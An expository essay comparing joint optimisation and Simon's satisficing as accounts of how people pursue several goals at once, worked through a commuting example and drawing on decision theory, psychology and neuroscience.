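# How people pursue several purposes at once: maximising a combined objective or meeting several requirements

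## The question and a worked example

One action often serves several purposes. A person may cycle to work to arrive on time, get some exercise and save the fare. Choosing such an action is harder than choosing one for a single purpose, because the option that does most for one purpose is often poor for another. Driving, for example, is faster than cycling but gives no exercise. There are two main accounts of how people choose. In one, they weigh the purposes against each other and choose whatever is best overall. In the other, which goes back to the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, they decide what level is good enough for each purpose and choose an action that reaches every level.

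A purpose is something a person wants an action to bring about. Psychologists usually call it a goal. A side effect is not a purpose, so if a cyclist doesn't care about fitness, exercise is not a purpose of her ride, even though she gets fitter. Psychologists call an activity that serves more than one goal a multifinal means. *Multiple Goals*, a video lecture from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, uses cycling as its example, because it is a form of transport that is also healthy, cheap and good for the environment.

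In the same lecture, goals form a hierarchy, with broad aims such as health and wealth at the top and the means to them below. One purpose of an action can therefore be a means to another. The commuter wants to reach the office in order to earn a living, so she does not have to choose between these two purposes. But neither speed nor exercise is a means to the other, and she usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The two accounts differ over cases like this.

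### How people choose and how they ought to choose

Three questions about such choices are easy to confuse. The first is how people actually choose, which covers what they look at, what they compare and when they stop looking. The second is how they should choose. The third is whether an observer could describe their choices as if they had maximised something, whatever they were thinking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* divides the question of how people ought to choose into two parts. A normative theory gives the standard for judging a decision, and a prescriptive theory gives advice to someone with particular abilities. The entry compares this to arithmetic. Peano's axioms, the usual formal foundation for the whole numbers, determine which sums are correct, but they don't explain how to teach a child to add or describe how the child thinks. Similarly, "best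 overall" could be the right standard for a commuter's decision even if the most useful advice were to find an option that is quick enough and gets her moving, and even if real commuters did neither.

Civil servants who compare policies often score each option on every criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, classes this method as normative or prescriptive, not descriptive. It identifies the option decision-makers should choose if they want to be consistent with preferences they have already stated. Its use in government is therefore not evidence that people add up weighted scores when they decide on their own.

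Actual practice can be far from the standard. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield (1959) described a model of rational planning in which the planner lists every course of action, works out the consequences of each and chooses the one with the preferred consequences. He and a colleague had expected the Chicago Housing Authority, which they thought one of the best-run housing agencies in the United States, to roughly follow this model. They found that it had considered no major alternative to the large slum-clearance projects it was already building.

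The economist Milton Friedman defended "as if" models, which may leave out the causes of a decision so long as people behave as the model predicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, saying that a commuter behaves as if she maximised a score therefore concedes that she does not really do so. She may have bought her bicycle because her sister had one. Her reason hardly matters for a traffic forecast, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how she chose, since Simon's idea of "good enough" concerns how a person searches, when she stops and how she combines information. The two accounts differ mainly over how people actually choose, and observing their choices may not show which account is right, because under some conditions both fit the same choices.

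### The commuting example

Suppose a commuter cares about speed and exercise on her way to work, and she has five options. The scores are imaginary, and higher scores are better.

| Option | Speed | Exercise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bus and walk | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Electric bicycle | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| Bicycle | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Running | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Running scores zero for speed because it marks the bottom of the scale, not because a runner stands still.

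Adding the two scores to get the total in the last column makes sense only if a point of speed is worth as much to the commuter as a point of exercise. A purpose's weight is how much one unit of it counts in a combined score, and the totals in the table use equal weights. If speed counted double, the car would come first with 100, ahead of the electric bicycle (94), the bicycle (90), the bus (85) and running (55).

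Weights are easy to get wrong. The Government Analysis Function warns against asking people how important a criterion is, because they may give something like safety a heavy weight even when the options barely differ in safety. It recommends asking how much the change from the worst level to the best would matter on each criterion. The commuter should ask herself whether she would rather go from the slowest journey to the fastest or from the least exercise to the most.

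Some options can be compared without weights. The electric bicycle scores higher than the bus on both speed (38 to 35) and exercise (18 to 15), so anyone who wants more of both has a reason to prefer it, however she trades one against the other. The bus is a dominated option, meaning that another option scores at least as high on every purpose and higher on at least one.

None of the other four options is dominated, and the set of undominated options is called the efficient frontier. Each step along it trades speed for exercise. Moving from the car to the electric bicycle loses 12 points of speed and gains 18 of exercise. Moving from there to the ordinary bicycle loses 13 and gains 22, and moving from the ordinary bicycle to running loses 25 and gains only 15. To choose among the four, the commuter has to decide either how much exercise makes up for a given loss of speed or how much of each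 is enough.

Dominance is a safe reason for dropping an option, but it seldom rules out many. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) warns that cases of it are few in practice and that small errors in the scores can create or remove them. Here it holds in only one of the ten pairs, and it would disappear if the electric bicycle's speed were 34 instead of 38. It also depends on the table including every purpose that matters to the commuter. Someone who takes the bus may have a third purpose, such as reading on the way or not buying an expensive machine, and the bus may no longer be dominated once that purpose is added. An observer who sees somebody choose a dominated option should first check whether the list of purposes is right.

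### Four rules for choosing

A person with several purposes may combine them into a single score or judge each separately. She may also look for the best option or stop at one that is good enough. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two distinctions. Contrasting "maximising a combined objective" with "meeting several requirements" changes both at once. Treating the distinctions separately gives four rules.

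| | Seeks the best | Stops at good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds purposes up** | Highest total: bicycle | First total of at least 50: car |
| **Judges them separately** | Fastest with exercise of at least 15: electric bicycle | First with speed of at least 30 and exercise of at least 15: bus |

All four commuters have the same options with the same scores and examine the options in the order of the first table, but each travels to work in a different way.

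Joint optimisation means combining all purposes into one score and choosing the option that scores highest. The commuter who follows this rule works out five totals and takes the bicycle, which scores 65. She has to look at everything before choosing, and the order in which she looks does not affect her choice.

Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. The level a person regards as good enough is her aspiration level. Suppose a commuter sets a single aspiration level of 50 for the total score. She looks at the car, finds that it scores exactly 50, and stops, so she never learns that the bicycle would have scored 65. She also gets no exercise, which her rule permits because the car's speed makes up for it in the total.

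This is satisficing, although people usually connect the word with separate requirements. Simon began with a case of this form in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). A man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that is at least that high. He considers only the price, which is a single quantity, and so is a combined score. A person can therefore weigh her purposes against each other exactly as the joint optimiser does and still satisfice.

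Constrained optimisation means maximising one purpose among the options that meet the aspiration levels for the others. A commuter who insists on at least 15 points of exercise rules out the car, which leaves four options. The fastest of these is the electric bicycle, with 38. Machine-learning engineers use the same rule when they have no sound way to combine several measures into one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, they make a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) as accurate as possible while keeping its false-alarm rate and running time acceptable.

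The rule treats the purposes differently, and the result can depend on which one the person maximises and what minimum she sets for the other. If the commuter sought the most exercise among options with a speed of at least 30, she would again take the electric bicycle. If she required a speed of only 25, she would take the ordinary bicycle.

Constrained satisficing is satisficing with a separate aspiration level for each purpose, all of which an option must meet. People usually mean this rule when they contrast Simon's account with joint optimisation, and *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) uses "satisfices" in this sense. With levels of 30 for speed and 15 for exercise, the commuter rejects the car, which is fast enough but gives no exercise. The bus meets both levels, so she chooses it and stops searching. She never considers the electric bicycle, which is next on the list and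 dominates the bus.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how much time and effort looking further would have taken. Bounded rationality means reasonable choice by someone with limited knowledge, time and computing power, and stopping at the bus may well be an example. Resource rationality is the more specific view that people use the mental procedure that gives the best result after taking into account the time and effort of thinking.

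The order of the list affects only the two commuters who stop early. If they worked through it from the bottom, the one with a single level for the total would choose running, which scores 55. The one with two levels would reject running and the bicycle as too slow and take the electric bicycle. So evidence that people stop early doesn't show that they judge their purposes separately, and a person who judges them separately may still examine every option.

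Requirements alone do not always single out one option. The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* describes setting a minimum on each criterion as a way to draw up a shortlist, for instance of candidates for a job interview. Three of the commuter's options reach a speed of 30, four reach 15 for exercise, and two, the bus and the electric bicycle, reach both. Choosing between those two requires something further, such as the order of search or a wish for the most speed. In psychology, Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011) reason in *The multifinality constraints effect* that means which advance several goals at once must be fewer than the means to any single goal, because they have more conditions to meet.

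Authors do not agree on the names of these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats setting levels for some goals and maximising another as a hybrid of optimising and satisficing. *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* (Eilon, 1972) classes converting goals into constraints as optimising. "Satisficing" may mean meeting one threshold, as for the man selling his house, or several, as for a person who compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige. When an author reports that people "satisfice", readers learn little about how those people handle several purposes unless they know which rule the author means.

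### Constraints as outside limits and as purposes

The word "constraint" has a similar ambiguity. Sometimes it means an outside limit that fixes which options a person has, such as a budget. In a standard textbook problem, which also appears in the manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, a firm wants the most profitable mix of products but has only so much skilled labour and machine time. Some limits of this kind lie within the body, and Simon included an organism's top speed and its limited power to compute.

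At other times a constraint is a purpose that the person treats as a requirement. In the Chicago Booth lecture, someone looking for romance is "constrained" by the wish to find a partner their family approves of. This person could marry somebody the family dislikes, but wants the family's approval as well as romance.

Two commuters may both rule out driving, one because she cannot afford a car and the other because driving gives her no exercise. If each were given a car, the first might start to drive, but the second would have no new reason to. The second commuter can also relax her requirement if no option meets it, whereas the first cannot increase her budget by deciding to want less.

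Outside limits apply to people whichever rule they follow. Suppose the electric bicycle is too expensive. The bus is no longer dominated, because the electric bicycle was the only option that beat it on both purposes, and the commuter who wants the fastest journey with at least 15 points of exercise now takes the bus. The joint optimiser still rides her bicycle, but she too chooses only from what she can afford. Keeping within a budget is therefore consistent with joint optimisation. If she refused to go below a minimum amount of exercise for any gain in speed, that would count against it, at least in the simple form where she adds up weighted scores.

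It is not always clear which kind of constraint applies. The commuter may be unable to spend more than a certain amount, or may just prefer to spend little. Firms have the same difficulty. *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that a firm that wants high profit, a large market share, little environmental damage and low equipment costs may have no obvious way to decide which of these to maximise and which to treat as constraints.

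Banfield separates a planner's ends from the conditions that limit which actions are open to the planner. He divides the ends into those the planner actively seeks and contextual ends, which nobody is pursuing at the moment but which cannot be sacrificed without loss. His example is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. No outside limit stopped the man from lighting the fire, but keeping the house was a contextual end that he left out when he chose.

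## The case for a single combined objective

A person who gives each option a single score covering everything she cares about has to weigh its gains against its losses. The man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats would have kept it if he had scored his options this way. The most developed version of this idea is multi-attribute utility theory, which the American decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. An attribute, such as minutes of travel, measures how far an option achieves a purpose, and a utility is a number that is higher for options a person prefers more.

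### Adding up weighted scores

The simplest formula in the theory is a weighted sum. For two purposes, the course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* write it as

u(x₁, x₂) = k u₁(x₁) + (1 − k) u₂(x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two purposes that an option provides. The functions u₁ and u₂ turn each amount into a score between 0 and 1, and k is the weight on the first purpose. With more purposes, each has its own weight, and the weights add up to 1. The functions need not be straight lines. For example, a commuter may care a great deal about cutting an hour's journey to fifty minutes and hardly at all about cutting twenty minutes to ten.

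The choice depends heavily on the weights. In the commuting example, the bicycle scores highest when speed and exercise count equally, and the car scores highest when speed counts double. The two tie at 80 when a point of speed is worth 1.6 points of exercise. Running scores highest when a point of speed is worth less than 0.6 points of exercise. So if a commuter adds up these scores and cycles to work, an observer can infer only that she values a point of speed at between 0.6 and 1.6 points of exercise.

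The electric bicycle never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. It comes closest at a rate of 1.6, where it scores 78.8, slightly below both the car and the bicycle. Yet no other option dominates it, and a commuter who wanted the fastest journey that included a minimum amount of exercise would choose it.

### Purposes that are worth more together

A weighted sum is suitable only if the purposes do not interact. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states two conditions that help to establish this. Preferential independence, which applies when there are at least three purposes, means that the rate at which a person would trade one purpose for another does not depend on the level of the rest. For example, a commuter would give up the same amount of speed for exercise whatever the fare. Utility independence concerns gambles. Suppose one route always takes thirty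 minutes and another takes twenty or forty-five, depending on traffic. If journey time is utility independent of exercise, the commuter's choice between the routes does not depend on how much exercise she will get.

For two purposes, Keeney had proved that if each is utility independent of the other, the person's utility is either a weighted sum or a formula with one extra term, in which the two scores are multiplied together:

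u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) u₁u₂

If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, each purpose is worth more when the other is present, and if they add up to more than 1, each is worth less.

Suppose the commuter can shower at the office if she arrives early. Exercise and a fast journey then each make the other worth more to her, because exercise gives her a reason to shower and a fast journey gives her the time. Let k₁ and k₂ both be 0.3. The fastest journey with no exercise has a utility of 0.3, and so does the slowest journey with the most exercise, but the fastest journey with the most exercise has a utility of 1.

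She then chooses between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her either both the fastest journey and the most exercise or neither, and the second gives her exactly one of the two. Each gamble gives her an even chance of speed and an even chance of exercise, so anyone whose utility is a weighted sum of the two would be indifferent between them. But she prefers the first, which has an expected utility of 0.5, against 0.3 for the second.

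The extra term favours options that serve every purpose to some degree. If we rescale the scores in the commuting table to run from 0 to 1, the formula gives the bus 0.37 and the car 0.30, although their totals were equal before. The electric bicycle can now win too. With constants of 0.5 for speed and 0.1 for exercise, it scores 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the car and 0.47 for the ordinary bicycle.

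This kind of interaction is hard to detect when nothing is uncertain. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so a weighted sum of suitably adjusted scores would rank the five options in the same order, and only the gambles would reveal the difference. The course notes say that weighted sums represent people's preferences reasonably well when there is little uncertainty, and recommend them as a first approximation for complex problems.

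Researchers have fitted such formulas to people's judgements. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula had eight constants and allowed the three factors to interact. They also asked each pilot to pick the better landing in each of forty pairs, and considered the choices a satisfactory match with the formula. Keeney himself modelled the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against the waste of blood that passed its legal limit of 21 days.

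Such a match does not show that people follow the formula unaided. Keeney recommends formal analysis because he thinks it very difficult to weigh conflicting purposes and uncertain consequences consistently in one's head. Simon went further and denied that people have weights for their purposes at all.

### The argument from dominated options

One argument that people ought to combine their purposes starts from the commuter who stopped at the bus:

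1. Nobody should take an option if she could have had another that is at least as good for every purpose and better for one.
2. A person who takes the first option that reaches a separate level for each purpose may do exactly this. The commuter took the bus when she could have had the electric bicycle.
3. A person who takes the option with the highest weighted total never does this, as long as every weight is above zero, because a dominated option always has a lower total than the option that dominates it.
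4. So people should add up their purposes and not set separate levels.

Suppose, however, that a commuter has heard only of the car and the bus. She compares their weighted totals, giving exercise slightly more weight than speed. The bus has the higher total, so she takes it, and she too ends up with a dominated option. Choosing the highest weighted total ensures only that none of the options she examined dominates her choice.

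The argument is also wrong about which part of the rule causes the problem. The first commuter missed the electric bicycle because she stopped looking, while the one who sought the fastest option with enough exercise found it. A commuter who added up her purposes but accepted any total of at least 50 would take the bus if she looked at it first. So the argument supports continuing to look, at least when that takes little time or effort, but not using weights.

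### The argument from exploitation

A second argument is that people whose trade-offs are inconsistent can lose money to anyone who notices. Imagine three second-hand bicycles, with higher scores better:

| Bicycle | Speed | Comfort | Luggage space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A commuter compares three options, red, blue and green, on speed, comfort and luggage space. She takes them two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more of these criteria. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021) mention in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that someone looking for an apartment might use this rule. The commuter prefers red to blue for its speed and comfort, blue to green for its speed and luggage space, and green to red for its comfort and luggage space, so her preferences form a cycle.

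If she owns the red bicycle and will pay £5 for any swap she prefers, a dealer can sell her the green one, then the blue one, then the red one again. She ends up with the bicycle she started with and £15 less. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. It cannot happen to someone who gives each bicycle a single fixed score and chooses by it, because she would pay only for swaps that raise the score, and three such swaps could not return her to the bicycle she started with. With equal weights, all three bicycles score 6, so she would not pay for any of the swaps.

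The argument assumes that she would pay for each swap, does not see where the swaps are leading, and learns nothing on the way that changes her mind. Even if all this is true, the argument supports only part of what a single score requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a person's choices among gambles fit a single utility scale. The money pump supports one of them, that her preferences must not go in circles. She must also be able to compare every pair of options, which the entry describes as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Another condition rules out giving one purpose absolute priority over another. A commuter who always takes the option with the most exercise, and considers speed only to break ties, violates this condition, but her preferences do not go in circles, so the money pump does not work on her.

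A dealer can't do this to someone with fixed aspiration levels either. Once she has a bicycle that is good enough in every respect, she has no reason to pay for another. She might agree to a free swap for one that is worse in every respect but still above her levels, which would be another case of ending up with a dominated option.

The argument is also weaker for a person who knows only some of the options. To exploit her, the dealer has to bring back options she has already seen while she learns nothing new, but in ordinary life people often learn something from a new option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an animal for which the foods available now are a clue to what it will find later. Its choices over time may go in a circle and still get it the most food.

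Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, say there is little evidence that inconsistent preferences damage people's wealth, health or happiness. This suggests that people can manage without a single consistent score. It doesn't refute the money-pump argument, though, since money pumps may be rare only because few people try to run them, or because victims notice after one round.

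### Goal systems theory

Psychologists also use a combined objective to describe how people actually choose. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) explains motivation in cognitive terms, in which goals and the means to them are linked in the mind, some more strongly than others. In the Chicago Booth lecture, Ayelet Fishbach, one of the theory's authors, calls the governing principle "maximizing attainment", meaning that people choose actions that do as much good as possible for as many goals as possible, and as little harm as possible to their other goals.

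The principle predicts that if two means serve a person's main goal equally well, she will choose the one that also serves another goal. If two routes to work are equally fast, a commuter who needs bread will take the one that passes a bakery. The principle also predicts that a new goal can change her choice even when the options stay the same. If her doctor tells her to exercise more, cycling to work becomes more attractive, although it is no faster than before.

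The theory also includes an opposing effect. According to what Fishbach calls the dilution principle, the more goals a means serves, the less strongly people associate it with each one. People may therefore prefer a means that serves only one goal. Experiments have found both preferences, so the theory makes a definite prediction only if it also specifies which effect will be stronger in a given case.

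People could follow Fishbach's principle without precise weights, despite the word "maximizing". The commuter who needs bread doesn't have to decide how many minutes the bread is worth, because the route past the bakery is just as fast. Harder cases require a trade-off that the principle does not specify. The bus, the electric bicycle and the ordinary bicycle all provide some speed and some exercise, so they tie on the number of goals served. A weighted total would break the tie, but so would a minimum level for each goal, which is closer to the several conditions that Köpetz and colleagues have in mind.

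The strength of a link is how readily cycling brings fitness to mind, so it is not a weight either. A person may care a great deal about fitness without thinking of it when she gets on her bicycle. The importance of a goal may also change as she pursues it. *The Psychology of Multiple Goal Pursuit* (Fernandez and Kruglanski, 2019) relates switching between goals to how committed people are and how much progress they have made, a relationship that is hard to represent with a fixed k.

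### A common scale of value in the brain

If people compare unlike things by putting them on one scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency, the brain may contain a signal that corresponds to it. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a commentary on this research, describes a single scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choice and concludes that we should expect to find one somewhere in the nervous system. But the mathematics shows only that consistent choices fit a single scale, and as with Friedman's "as if" models, they would do so whether or not the brain used one.

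The evidence for a common currency comes largely from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In an experiment reported by Bownds (2009) in *where our brain computes value*, Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made real decisions about buying food, other goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain), rose and fell with the value people put on all three.

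Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies, covering 3,857 participants, to find brain areas where many studies had seen activity rise or fall with value. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value. It did so both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, for money as well as for rewards such as food. In some other areas, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others, perhaps because these areas respond to anything exciting or important, whether good or bad. The method measures how consistently studies find an effect in the same place, but not how large the effect is.

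Hayden and Niv accept these correlations but deny that they show a common currency. Researchers infer how much a person values something from her choices, so anything that affects choice, such as attention or preparation to move, will also correlate with value. The fMRI study *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* notes that overlapping activity for different goods is consistent with a common scale but does not prove it, and that in studies that use only rewards, more valuable things also attract more attention.

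Recordings from single neurons are also ambiguous. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. On a common scale, a reward's value would not depend on the alternative. Other experiments have found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence supports signals that depend on the alternatives.

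Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a scale that allows addition, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they respond to a single offer of 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had done this experiment. Even a positive result would apply only to amounts of one good. Researchers would need a similar result for two different goods to show that the brain adds up purposes, as joint optimisation requires.

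Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without storing the value of each option, by becoming more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The animal may end up always choosing the third, so its tendencies to choose the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. These tendencies lead to the best result, but they don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

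Some human choices fit this account better than one based on stored values. Hayden and Niv report an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. The experimenters then had them choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. People tended to choose the punishing option, which makes sense if they had learned to pick it over its partner but not if they were comparing stored values.

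Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the finding in its title and describes causal evidence for the area's role as sparse. However, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, conclude that the area does help to compare values. A 2025 paper, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews the evidence for value signals there. Some neurons respond to a smell that an animal associates with a certain juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The juice hasn't changed but the animal wants it less, so these neurons do more than identify the juice. This still doesn't show that they put juice on the same scale as other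 goods.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the common currency. He replies that an animal that learns tendencies directly still needs a common scale while learning, because it strengthens or weakens each tendency according to the total reward that follows, and that total combines different things, such as food and safety. This is true of the standard learning models, but only because their designers give the learner a single measure of reward from the start. Part of the dispute is whether the brain has such a measure.

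Sripada also answers Walasek and Brown's objection that a common currency would fix the rate of exchange between two purposes, whereas people's rates seem to change with the options on offer. Suppose employers are evenly divided between a candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic. If a third candidate who closely resembles the first is added, the first loses much of her support, while the second loses very little. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves at random between personality and work ethic while evidence for each candidate builds up on a single scale. When attention is on personality, the two similar candidates share the advantage. The model keeps the common scale but drops the fixed weights of multi-attribute utility theory, because a person's choice depends on where her attention happens to fall.

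Sripada makes a larger concession about simple rules of choice, such as repeatedly discarding every option that lacks some important feature. He agrees that people often use such rules, and that they do not calculate an overall value for each option when they do. But he thinks value still matters earlier, when people learn which rules give good results for the time and effort they take. So if a commuter rejects every option that is too slow or gives too little exercise, Sripada can say that a common scale led her to adopt this rule, but not that she used one to choose between the bus and the bicycle.

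## Simon's case for meeting several requirements

Simon rejected the single combined score because he thought people could not work one out. In his 1955 paper, he argued that to choose as economists then assumed, a person would have to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and usually also know what each option would lead to, or at least how likely each result was. He wrote that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complex.

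Simon's own proposal had little evidence behind it at that stage either. He based it on introspection and everyday observation, which he called "casual empiricism", and he did not claim that people always choose this way. The paper does not use "satisficing" or "bounded rationality", the terms now most closely associated with him. He began using "satisficing" in 1956, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces "bounded rationality" to a book he published in 1957.

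### Satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes

Simon first replaced the full scale of values with two, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. In his example of a man selling a house, every price of $15,000 or more has a value of 1. Chess has three values, for a win, a draw and a loss.

One objection is that a seller who considers any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon gave two main answers. The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so he never chooses between the two. Or his satisfaction may rise steeply up to a certain price and then level off, so that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, approximate the full scale well. With the second answer, Simon concedes that the seller may have a full scale after all. The first answer doesn't involve that concession, but it doesn't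 explain why the seller should accept $15,000 rather than hold out for more.

Using only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, saves a great deal of work because a person can limit what she finds out. She first thinks of some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option that might lead to one of them, and only then investigates that option closely. A commuter who needs to arrive within forty minutes has to know whether the bus takes less than that, but not how much less. Simon tried the method on two chess positions. He estimated that the rules allowed about 10²⁴ different continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for a clearly good result, he could examine fewer than 100 of them.

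He also compared the method with linear programming, a mathematical technique for planning production. A planner can check whether a plan is feasible, that is, whether it stays within limits such as the available labour and steel, or go on to look for the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. If she wants only a pay-off above a certain amount, she can add that requirement as one more limit and check it like the others. Her purpose then has the same form as an outside limit, although she can still choose to relax the pay-off requirement.

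### A separate level for each component

The second step deals with several purposes. The standard theory requires a single number for each outcome, so Simon observed that it "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He proposed a list of numbers instead, one for each component of the outcome. Someone comparing two jobs, for example, would give each job separate numbers for salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige.

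If V₁, V₂ and so on are the components of an outcome, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the levels the person regards as good enough, then the outcome is satisfactory when

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

Under constrained satisficing, the person compares salary only with her required level for salary and climate only with her required level for climate, so she never needs to put the two on one scale. But nothing can make up for a shortfall in either. If she requires at least £40,000 and a mild climate, she turns down £39,000 in the mildest climate in the country and £200,000 somewhere cold.

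Simon applied the same rule to two other problems. The first is a group decision, where the components are the pay-offs to different members, and a decision is satisfactory if it gives each member enough. The second is a choice under uncertainty, where the components are the results that a single option might have. Economists usually weight each result by its probability, but under Simon's rule an option passes only if every result it might have is satisfactory.

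Taken literally, the rule would probably require a commuter who must be at work by nine to reject every route, because any of them could someday make her late. To use the rule, she has to ignore remote possibilities or set a required level of reliability, such as arriving on time 95 days in 100.

### The missing weights

Simon admitted that a more complete theory was possible in principle. If a person could measure both her pay-offs and the cost of finding further options in money, she could add them up and work out how long it was worth searching. The "central argument" of his paper was that she usually can't, because she does not know the costs and does not have "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off".

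The rest of his case depends on this premise, which is a psychological claim and could be false. In Keeney's account, a formula matched the Air Force pilots' choices fairly well, but they were judging only the safety of landings, which they knew well. It is easier to believe that someone has no settled rate at which she would trade salary for prestige, especially if she has changed jobs only twice.

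Even if the premise is true, it counts more clearly against joint optimisation than in favour of separate levels, because a person without weights could choose in other ways. She could take whichever option is better on more criteria, like the buyer of second-hand bicycles, or choose by her most important purpose and use the others only to break ties. Simon preferred levels because they seemed to match how people behave and because they make the calculation easy.

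### Searching in order and changing the levels

The rule so far may leave several satisfactory options, or none. When there are several, Simon pointed out that people usually examine options one after another, and he assumed that they take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a move that forces checkmate plays it without looking for another. An observer therefore has to know the order of search to predict the choice. A house seller receives offers in a definite order, but Simon said he had no theory of the order in which a chess player thinks of moves.

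For the second case, he suggested that the levels change. A person's aspiration levels rise when she finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she finds them hard to come by. Falling levels eventually allow some option to pass. Rising levels reduce the number that pass, so over many similar choices a person may end up with nearly the same result as someone who was looking for the best. The commuter who required 30 points of speed and 15 of exercise had two satisfactory options, the bus and the electric bicycle. If that leads her to raise her level for speed to 36, only the electric bicycle passes. Someone who saw only her later journeys would have trouble telling her from a commuter who had always wanted the fastest journey with enough exercise.

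A person who finds nothing satisfactory can also look for new options without changing what she counts as satisfactory. The more an organism does this, the more persistent it is in Simon's terms. He had given students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to keep to the options he allowed, and tried to invent safer ones.

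The 1955 paper does not explain which aspiration level falls when there are several and only one needs to. If no option is both fast enough and healthy enough, the commuter could accept a slower journey or less exercise, and "the aspiration level falls" does not specify which. To choose, she seems to need a way to compare the two purposes, which Simon said she lacked. He and others returned to this problem in several ways.

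### An organism with several needs

In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon asked how simple a creature's method of choosing could be if the creature only had to stay alive. He imagined an organism in a large, bare space with widely scattered heaps of food. It can see a short distance, move at a fixed speed and store a limited amount of energy. It wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it and eats. If it has time left over, it rests.

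To calculate its chances, he treated the space as a maze of branching paths. Let p be the proportion of branch points that have food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The organism has to see food within H − v moves, because it needs v more to get there. The probability that it fails, and starves before its next meal, is therefore

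Q = (1 − p)^(dᵛ × (H − v))

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead. It sees 1,000 new points with each move, and the probability that none of them has food is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905. If it can go 100 moves without eating, it has 97 moves in which to see some food. The probability that it sees none is 0.905 to the power of 97, or about 1 in 16,000.

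The organism's risk of starving depends heavily on how far it can see, and also on how much energy it can store. If it could see only two moves ahead, each move would show it 100 new points and it would starve before its next meal more than a third of the time. If it instead kept its original eyesight but had enough energy for only 50 moves, the risk would be about 1 in 110. The formula assumes that every move brings new ground into view, which would not be true of an animal that kept doubling back. The notes to a loose computer version of the model, *4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, also describe vision and fairly direct movement as important where resources are rare.

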